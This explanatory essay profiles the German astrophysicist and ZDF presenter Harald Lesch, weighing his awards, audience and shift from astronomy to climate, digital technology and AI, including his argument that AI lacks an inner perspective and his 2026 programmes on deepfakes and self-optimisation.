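ZDF now puts such films online before it broadcasts them. On its *Terra X* page, the production company ndf lists a film on fear for streaming from 8 a.m. on 9 March 2026 and for television late the following evening. Lesch had already covered fear in *Leschs Kosmos* in 2018, focusing mainly on stress, trauma and the brain. The 2026 film is about how to counter fear before populists exploit it.

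### How many people watch

The most precise figure comes from ZDF's 2018 brochure, when *Terra X Lesch & Co* had more than 330,000 subscribers. Lesch was 58, but about two thirds of the channel's users were aged 18 to 34, the age group ZDF had set it up to reach. The subscriber figure is now eight years old, and some of those counted may rarely watch.

The Eduard Rhein Foundation and LMU both credit Lesch with an audience of millions. This is plausible after 18 years on national television, but neither says whether it means one evening, one year or his whole career. Lesch, however, told Eimer that the media do not reach the people one sees in the street, and that scientists have to talk to them directly because people trust those they know.

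### Popular books on astronomy

Lesch's astronomy books cover many of the same topics as his programmes and lectures. With Jörn Müller he wrote *Kosmologie für Fußgänger* ("Cosmology for Pedestrians") and *Big Bang, zweiter Akt* ("Big Bang, Act Two", 2003), which is about the search for signs of life in space. *Die kürzeste Geschichte allen Lebens* ("The Shortest History of All Life", 2008), written with the historian and journalist Harald Zaun, is a history of the universe and of life on Earth, including dinosaurs and early humans.

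His favourite lecture covers the same long story. He told UBTaktuell that the lecture goes back to *The History of Nature*, a 1948 book by the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which combined Lesch's enthusiasm for science with his fondness for history.

In *Kosmologisch* ("Cosmo-logical", 2017), Lesch begins with Alexander von Humboldt, who based his *Kosmos* on 16 public lectures in Berlin in the winter of 1827/28. Similarly, more than a quarter of Lesch's book consists of extracts from his own recorded lectures. His later titles include *Was hat das Universum mit mir zu tun?* ("What Does the Universe Have to Do with Me?", 2019) and *Die Entdeckung der Milchstraße* ("The Discovery of the Milky Way"), which the Münchner Kammerspiele list among his most recent.

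### What the awards were for

Lesch won two important awards in 2005 for explaining science. One was the Communicator Award, worth €50,000, which goes to researchers who make their work understandable to the public. The DFG and the Stifterverband, an association of private donors to science, chose him from 44 applications.

The other was the DPG's *Medaille für Naturwissenschaftliche Publizistik*, a silver medal for science journalism. The Hochschule für Philosophie München translates it as a medal "for best scientific publication", which sounds like a prize for a research paper, but *Publizistik* means journalism and other writing for the public. Earlier winners included Peter Lustig, the presenter of a children's television programme.

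Lesch won the Bavarian Television Award in 2012. The school's page lists two German Television Awards for best infotainment, in 2018 for a *Terra X* trilogy on Martin Luther and in 2020 for *Leschs Kosmos*. Neither of these was for astronomy, and Lesch shares both with the teams that made the programmes. Eimer's portrait, published in January 2021, also mentions a German Television Award, but the years given here come from the school's page.

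In 2019 Lesch received the Hanns Joachim Friedrichs Award for television journalism. Friedrichs, a news presenter, advised journalists to keep their distance and not align themselves with any cause, even a good one. That advice is an odd fit for Lesch, who told UBTaktuell that he fights "alternative facts" with everything at his disposal.

Lesch received the Cross of Merit First Class of the Order of Merit of the Federal Republic in 2023 and the Bavarian Maximilian Order for Science and Art in 2024. Both honour a person's wider service or achievement, so the school's page is too narrow when it lists them under awards for science communication on television. His honorary citizenship of Munich also recognises wider service or achievement. When he received it, LMU's president, Matthias Tschöp, called him an outstanding ambassador for the university.

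Physicists, television professionals and politicians, who rarely honour the same person, have therefore all thought highly of Lesch. But their judgements were not independent. The DPG mentioned the Communicator Award when it announced its own medal a few months later, and the Eduard Rhein Foundation cited his many earlier awards when explaining its own. His fifteen prizes are thus weaker evidence than fifteen independent assessments would be.

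The awards are no evidence that his programmes are accurate. The DPG's members were well placed to judge the physics, but in its press release the DPG praised his storytelling and reported no check of the content. To assess accuracy, specialists would have to look for errors in a sample of episodes. Measuring the effect on viewers would require testing their knowledge before and after watching, and comparing them with people who had not watched.

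Lesch has doubts about the effect of science communication. He told UBTaktuell that by 2021 scientists had clearly had little success explaining how research works, because people wanted the absolute truth at once. In the same interview he said the highest honour he could receive was a school class telling him, "We believe you, you are an honorable man," which had almost made him weep.

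## From astronomy to climate, digital technology and AI

Eimer describes astronomy as a very unpolitical field in which a scientist speaking in public hardly risks a serious blunder or personal attacks. In the 2010s Lesch moved into subjects where he risked both. He took up climate change, then digital technology, partly as a climate problem, and then AI.

### Climate change and the AfD

In 2016 Lesch and Klaus Kamphausen published *Die Menschheit schafft sich ab* ("Humanity Is Abolishing Itself"). The title plays on *Deutschland schafft sich ab* ("Germany Is Abolishing Itself"), the politician Thilo Sarrazin's 2010 bestseller about immigration and birth rates. According to Eimer, Lesch's book explains in basic terms how humanity's ecological problems came about.

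An astrophysicist is better prepared for this subject than one might think. Climate physics starts by treating the Earth as a planet that absorbs sunlight and radiates the same amount of energy back into space:

S(1 − A)/4 = σT⁴

Here S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance (1,361 watts per square metre), A is the share that the Earth reflects (about 0.3) and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The factor of 4 appears because the Earth intercepts sunlight over the area of a disc but radiates from its whole surface, which is four times as large. The equation gives a temperature T of about 255 K, or −18 °C. The actual average surface temperature is about 15 °C, and the greenhouse effect accounts for the difference. Astronomers use the same balance to estimate temperatures on planets around other stars. But it does not determine how fast Germany should close its coal-fired power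 stations, or who should pay.

Lesch came up against this limit when he examined the basic programme of the AfD, a right-wing populist party. Eimer, who dates the broadcast to 2018, reports that Lesch checked the party's statements on climate change and the *Energiewende*, Germany's switch to renewable energy, sentence by sentence. This works well for factual statements, such as the programme's claim that carbon dioxide is indispensable to life. The claim is true but has no bearing on whether more of the gas warms the planet. But the party also made demands, such as abolishing the law that subsidises renewable electricity. A physicist can help to estimate what that would do to emissions, but voters have to decide how much that effect matters to them.

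Viewers sent Lesch hate mail, and he responded with an analysis of the psychology of hatred. That was a reasonable way to deal with abuse, but it would not have satisfied anyone who thought that a presenter on a publicly funded channel should not single out one party. A better defence on that point was that the AfD was the only party in the Bundestag that disputed the human causes of climate change.

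Lesch has also responded to the more general view that physicists should stick to physics, telling ZDF in 2025 that it still surprised him. "Well, that's just not so," he said, and argued that all science and philosophy begin with wonder. This explains why a physicist may ask about society or the soul, but not why viewers should give his answers more weight than other people's. Lesch's training is relevant to the greenhouse effect, but when he discusses what a society should value, he speaks as a citizen to an unusually large audience.

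His recent climate programmes are less combative. In a conversation ZDF published in July 2026, he and Joachim Keßler sat on a forest bench and discussed spruce, which is struggling as the climate changes, and the mixed woodland that foresters hope will last for generations.

### Digital technology as an accelerant

At the end of 2020 Lesch and the theologian Thomas Schwartz, his partner in two television series, published *Unberechenbar*. The title means both "incalculable" and "unpredictable", and the subtitle translates as "Life Is More Than an Equation". Eimer summarises the book as an enquiry, prompted by the coronavirus crisis, into what kind of society we want to live in. Its arguments cannot be credited to Lesch alone, but the subtitle fits what he later said about AI.

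The pandemic had also made him think about how digital media treat scientists. He told Eimer that a thoroughly digitalised public "tears down walls" and runs into the silence of the laboratory. The constant demand for virologists to say something, anything, clashed with the detail of their research. He thought the crisis had made science more accepted but had also shown that many people did not understand it.

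In the same interview Lesch gave an example of the short, repeatable sentence he recommends: unless we embed digitalisation in a strategy for sustainability, it will become an accelerant of climate change. He credited the sentence to the federal government's scientific advisory council on the environment, probably meaning the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which published a report on digitalisation in 2019. He considered the wording significant because such councils rarely use striking language.

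The warning is plausible because data centres and devices consume electricity, and if digital technology makes goods and travel cheaper, people may buy more of both. But software can also save energy, for instance by matching electricity demand to the supply of wind and solar power, which is why the sentence begins with "unless". Lesch's constant repetition may lead listeners to remember the accelerant and forget this condition.

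He also told Eimer that he still wanted to work on astrophysical questions, such as how galaxies drive their winds, and on environmental ethics, the ethics of digitalisation, instability in financial markets and the ability of algorithms to make judgements.

### Correlations without causes

In 2021, Lesch gave a lecture on algorithms at the Münchner Volkshochschule, Munich's adult education centre, as part of a series on humans and machines. Ingo Schenk recommended the lecture to readers of the insurer ERGO's online magazine, despite the magazine's enthusiasm for new technology. According to Schenk, Lesch discussed how neural networks develop, whether people can grasp the consequences of digitalisation at all, and how our perception changes when we rely on algorithms that recognise correlations but not causes.

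A neural network is a program made up of many simple calculating units with adjustable connections. During training, the program compares its output with the right answer for each example and changes the connections slightly to reduce the error. After millions of repetitions, it has picked up regularities in the examples, whatever caused those regularities.

Suppose such a network learns from hospital records that patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards. The correlation is real and helps to predict deaths. But doctors send people to intensive care because they are very ill, so a hospital that closed the unit to save lives would do the opposite. Statisticians write the difference like this:

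P(death | intensive care) ≠ P(death | do(intensive care))

The left side is the probability of death among patients who are in intensive care. The right side is the probability of death if doctors sent patients there regardless of how ill they were. More records of the same kind will not let researchers work out the right side from the left. They need an experiment, or knowledge from elsewhere of how patients end up in the unit.

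Lesch's warning therefore holds for algorithms that learn only from records. It applies less to newer systems that can act, for instance by writing a program, running it and correcting it when it fails. These systems intervene and observe the result, which is also how people learn about many causes.

### The conference on the limits of AI

From 29 to 31 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Hochschule für Philosophie München held a conference called "Grenzen Künstlicher Intelligenz?" ("Limits of Artificial Intelligence?"). Lesch edited the conference volume with Markus Maier and Benjamin Rathgeber, the school's professor of natural philosophy, which Lesch also teaches.

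Aristotle defined the human being as the animal endowed with reason. In *Vorwort* ("Preface"), the editors Rathgeber, Maier and Lesch wrote that engineers now seem able to reproduce that distinguishing feature for the first time, although scholars agree that current systems are only "weak AI".

The term comes from the American philosopher John Searle. Weak AI simulates mental abilities, whereas strong AI would really have them. In 1980 Searle illustrated the difference with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up which characters to pass back. His answers are so good that they take him for a native speaker, even though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it too only handles symbols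 according to rules.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man, the rulebook and the slips of paper together might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole rulebook and would still not understand Chinese. His critics think this begs the question, since the memorised rules might amount to a second mind that the man knows nothing about. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

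A system could outperform every human at every task and still count as weak AI in Searle's sense, if it understood nothing. With the volume, Rathgeber and colleagues wanted philosophers to help separate serious technical possibilities from unreasonable speculation, both utopian and dystopian. Searle's distinction cannot do that by itself, because it concerns whether a machine understands and puts no limit on what the machine can do.

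The other contributors looked for limits of AI in areas including mathematics, fairness and the ethics of chatbots that imitate the dead. One chapter, which Maier co-wrote, revisits a dispute over the perceptron, an early type of neural network. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that the simplest perceptrons cannot perform certain tasks, such as detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on. The proofs were correct, but networks with an additional layer can easily detect this, so anyone who claims a limit of AI has to specify which kind of AI it applies to.

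Lesch co-wrote the book's preface with two colleagues but wrote none of its nine chapters. The book is therefore better evidence of whom he associates with on AI than of his own theory of it.

### Television and the specialists

Lesch also discussed AI in *Achtung, KI!* ("Watch Out, AI!"), an edition of his television programme *Leschs Kosmos*. He explained why society had to respond to the AI revolution immediately if it wanted to keep control, according to *New interview about the impact of AI on our lives*, a notice from the Technical University of Munich. Nicolas Berberich, a researcher at the university, provided specialist knowledge.

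The call to keep control is Lesch's own, and it does not depend on strong AI. A system with no experiences can still be hard to stop if hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it. One can therefore accept everything in the conference preface about weak AI and still think the matter is urgent.

In 2023 Lesch and the science editor Marco Smolla talked to Hannah Bast, professor of algorithms and data structures at the University of Freiburg, on *Terra X Lesch & Co*. They discussed whether programs such as ChatGPT are really intelligent, how language models differ from search engines, why the breakthrough came when it did and what it would mean for jobs. Schenk reports that Bast illustrated her points by trying out AI programs live. This let viewers see for themselves where a program succeeded or failed.

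Other programmes have shown more practical uses. According to MIRMI's announcement, Lesch and Liyang Zhao hosted the October 2023 edition of *Leschs Kosmos* on Germany's ageing population, in which a doctor performed a remote ultrasound examination and a researcher presented a Bavarian project on the factory of the future.

Lesch's background qualifies him to judge some questions about AI but not others. He trained as a plasma physicist and did not make his name in computer science. He has spent decades with computer simulations, which makes him a good judge of the difference between a model and the thing modelled, and natural philosophy has long dealt with the relation between mind and matter. But he has no special knowledge of how a particular language model works or what the next one will be able to do. Bast and Berberich are better sources on those questions, and Lesch seems to recognise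 this, since he invites such people to discuss them.

### An evening on mind and nature

On 25 July 2024, Lesch and Vossenkuhl discussed mind and nature in the age of AI at the Catholic Academy in Bavaria. According to zur debatte (2024), they began with passages from Hannah Arendt's *Vita activa*, published in English as *The Human Condition*. Arendt had already asked whether people might one day be at the mercy of their own discoveries and inventions.

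The two men drew on Arendt and Martin Heidegger to distinguish knowing from thinking. Scientists acquire knowledge through research, while thinking means judging that knowledge critically and weighing its consequences. On this view, a society can know more and more without thinking any better. AI makes this problem more acute because it can increase the supply of knowledge very quickly.

They acknowledged that AI's ability to process huge amounts of data could improve weather forecasts and medical diagnosis, but spent most of the time on its risks. They considered how AI affects people's perception of reality, and what might happen if algorithms kept developing in ways researchers often could not follow. They also raised the possibility that AI could leave people *entmündigt*, a legal term for adults who have lost the right to manage their own affairs.

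Members of the audience asked how anyone can verify an AI's answers, who is responsible for using them and whether a machine could develop a sense of self. Another question was whether the world might need AI to become sustainable, which reversed Lesch's earlier warning about digitalisation and the climate. Zur debatte presents the discussion as a joint effort and seldom distinguishes between the speakers, so it shows what worried them more clearly than where Lesch and Vossenkuhl differed.

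### "No inner perspective"

Lesch gave his clearest answer about AI in a May 2025 interview with ZDF, which asked him whether AI could help to answer existential questions. He said no, because AI is an algorithm that judges purely on statistical grounds, even when left to itself. It lacks the inner perspective (*Innenperspektive*) that existential questions depend on. By this he meant the point of view of someone who has a place in time and space, has had experiences, and has hopes, visions and dreams.

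He finished with a joke in which someone asks an AI whether there is a God, and it answers, "There is now." The joke goes back to a 1954 story by the American writer Fredric Brown. It is an odd illustration of Lesch's argument, since the machine's power makes it frightening whether or not it has hopes and dreams.

The word "statistical" fits the way language models learn. In the main stage of training, a model adjusts its connections to get better at predicting the next word in a vast collection of texts. Developers then train it further by letting it attempt problems and reinforcing whatever leads to good answers. Such a system can do more than rearrange what people have already written. In November 2026 AI helped to produce a proof, not found in any existing text, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove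 since 1859.

Lesch was talking about existential questions, not mathematics, so the proof does not refute him. But it does weaken any argument that a machine must be incapable because it is statistical. The proof also does not settle whether the machine that helped to find it experienced anything, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line without knowing that.

Even if AI has no inner perspective, his argument has a gap, because ZDF had asked whether AI could *help*. Books have no hopes or dreams either, yet people who are grieving or afraid of death turn to them. An AI might likewise remind someone of what Arendt or Augustine wrote, or ask them a good question. Lesch's argument is stronger if he means that a machine cannot settle such a question for a person.

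His comments on plants in the same interview are also hard to reconcile with his certainty about machines. He said that research on the soul had amazed him, especially the case of a plant that changes the shape of its leaves to suit its neighbours, and he wondered who or what decides on the shape. He thought it legitimate to ask whether animals and plants have souls, and found scientists' results on the question highly interesting. So he treated surprising behaviour as a reason to keep the question open for plants but not for AI. He could defend the difference by pointing out that plants are alive and have evolved as we have, but his argument about AI relied on statistics rather than on whether it is alive.

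No instrument measures an inner perspective, so by the standard Lesch applied to astrophysics in his 2026 church address, his denial of one is a philosophical position rather than a scientific finding. The subject of his 2008 lecture, matter and consciousness, is similarly philosophical.

### Fakes and self-improvement in 2026

By 2026 ZDF was describing *Terra X Harald Lesch* as a series about AI, climate change and innovative medicine, without mentioning astronomy. In late July it announced an episode on AI clips and deepfakes. ZDF warned that deceptively realistic AI videos were flooding the digital world and making it harder to tell what is real.

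Lesch had already covered deepfakes on YouTube in 2021. ERGO's *Deepfake AI fakes Harald Lesch* explains that a program first learns a person's appearance and facial expressions. It can then put the person's face on somebody else, so that the person appears to say or do things they never said or did.

The 2026 programme also dealt with the people who fall for such videos. When Lesch asked about the dangers, his guest Katja Muñoz named four errors in thinking that make people easy to manipulate. Oferath (2026) reported in a Munich newspaper article, *Harald Lesch fragt nach KI-Gefahren* ("Harald Lesch Asks about the Dangers of AI"), that she called them the four horsemen of the apocalypse. Concentrating on viewers' habits makes sense because advice about spotting odd hands or stiff faces goes out of date as the fakes improve.

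ZDF has itself had problems with AI-generated images. In February 2026 its news programme *heute journal* showed AI-generated footage without labelling it, in a report on the US immigration authorities. The broadcaster removed the material and apologised, according to heise online's *ZDF: Report with fake AI video in "heute journal"*. In October, Warkus (2026) criticised AI images in history documentaries, including *Terra X*, in *Wenn die Wahrheit egal ist* ("When the Truth Doesn't Matter"). One example was a smoky Boston tavern in 1773, full of men in three-cornered hats plotting against the British. Warkus argued that such pictures reflect popular culture more than the events. Neither case involved Lesch, who teaches viewers to doubt realistic videos, but both affect the trust on which his programme depends.

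His two-part film on self-optimisation followed in November. *Harald Lesch in "Terra X"* (Viply, 2026) lists 23 November as the streaming date for both parts, and 24 November and 8 December as the television dates. AI is only one of the film's topics. On the page *Die Lüge der Selbstoptimierung* ("The Lie of Self-Optimisation"), ZDF advertises the first part as answering questions about strength training, protein shakes, creatine, collagen and genes. ZDF's description of the whole film includes AI coaching, and the second part deals with the border between humans and machines.

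ZDF's description sets out an ethical worry in stages. A technology begins as medical help. Healthy people then use it to gain an advantage over their competitors, and eventually society expects everyone to have it. Declining it is then no longer simply a private choice. None of this requires a conscious machine. In a brain-computer interface of the kind Lesch sees in the film, software typically learns which electrical signals from a paralysed patient's brain go with which movements the patient intends.
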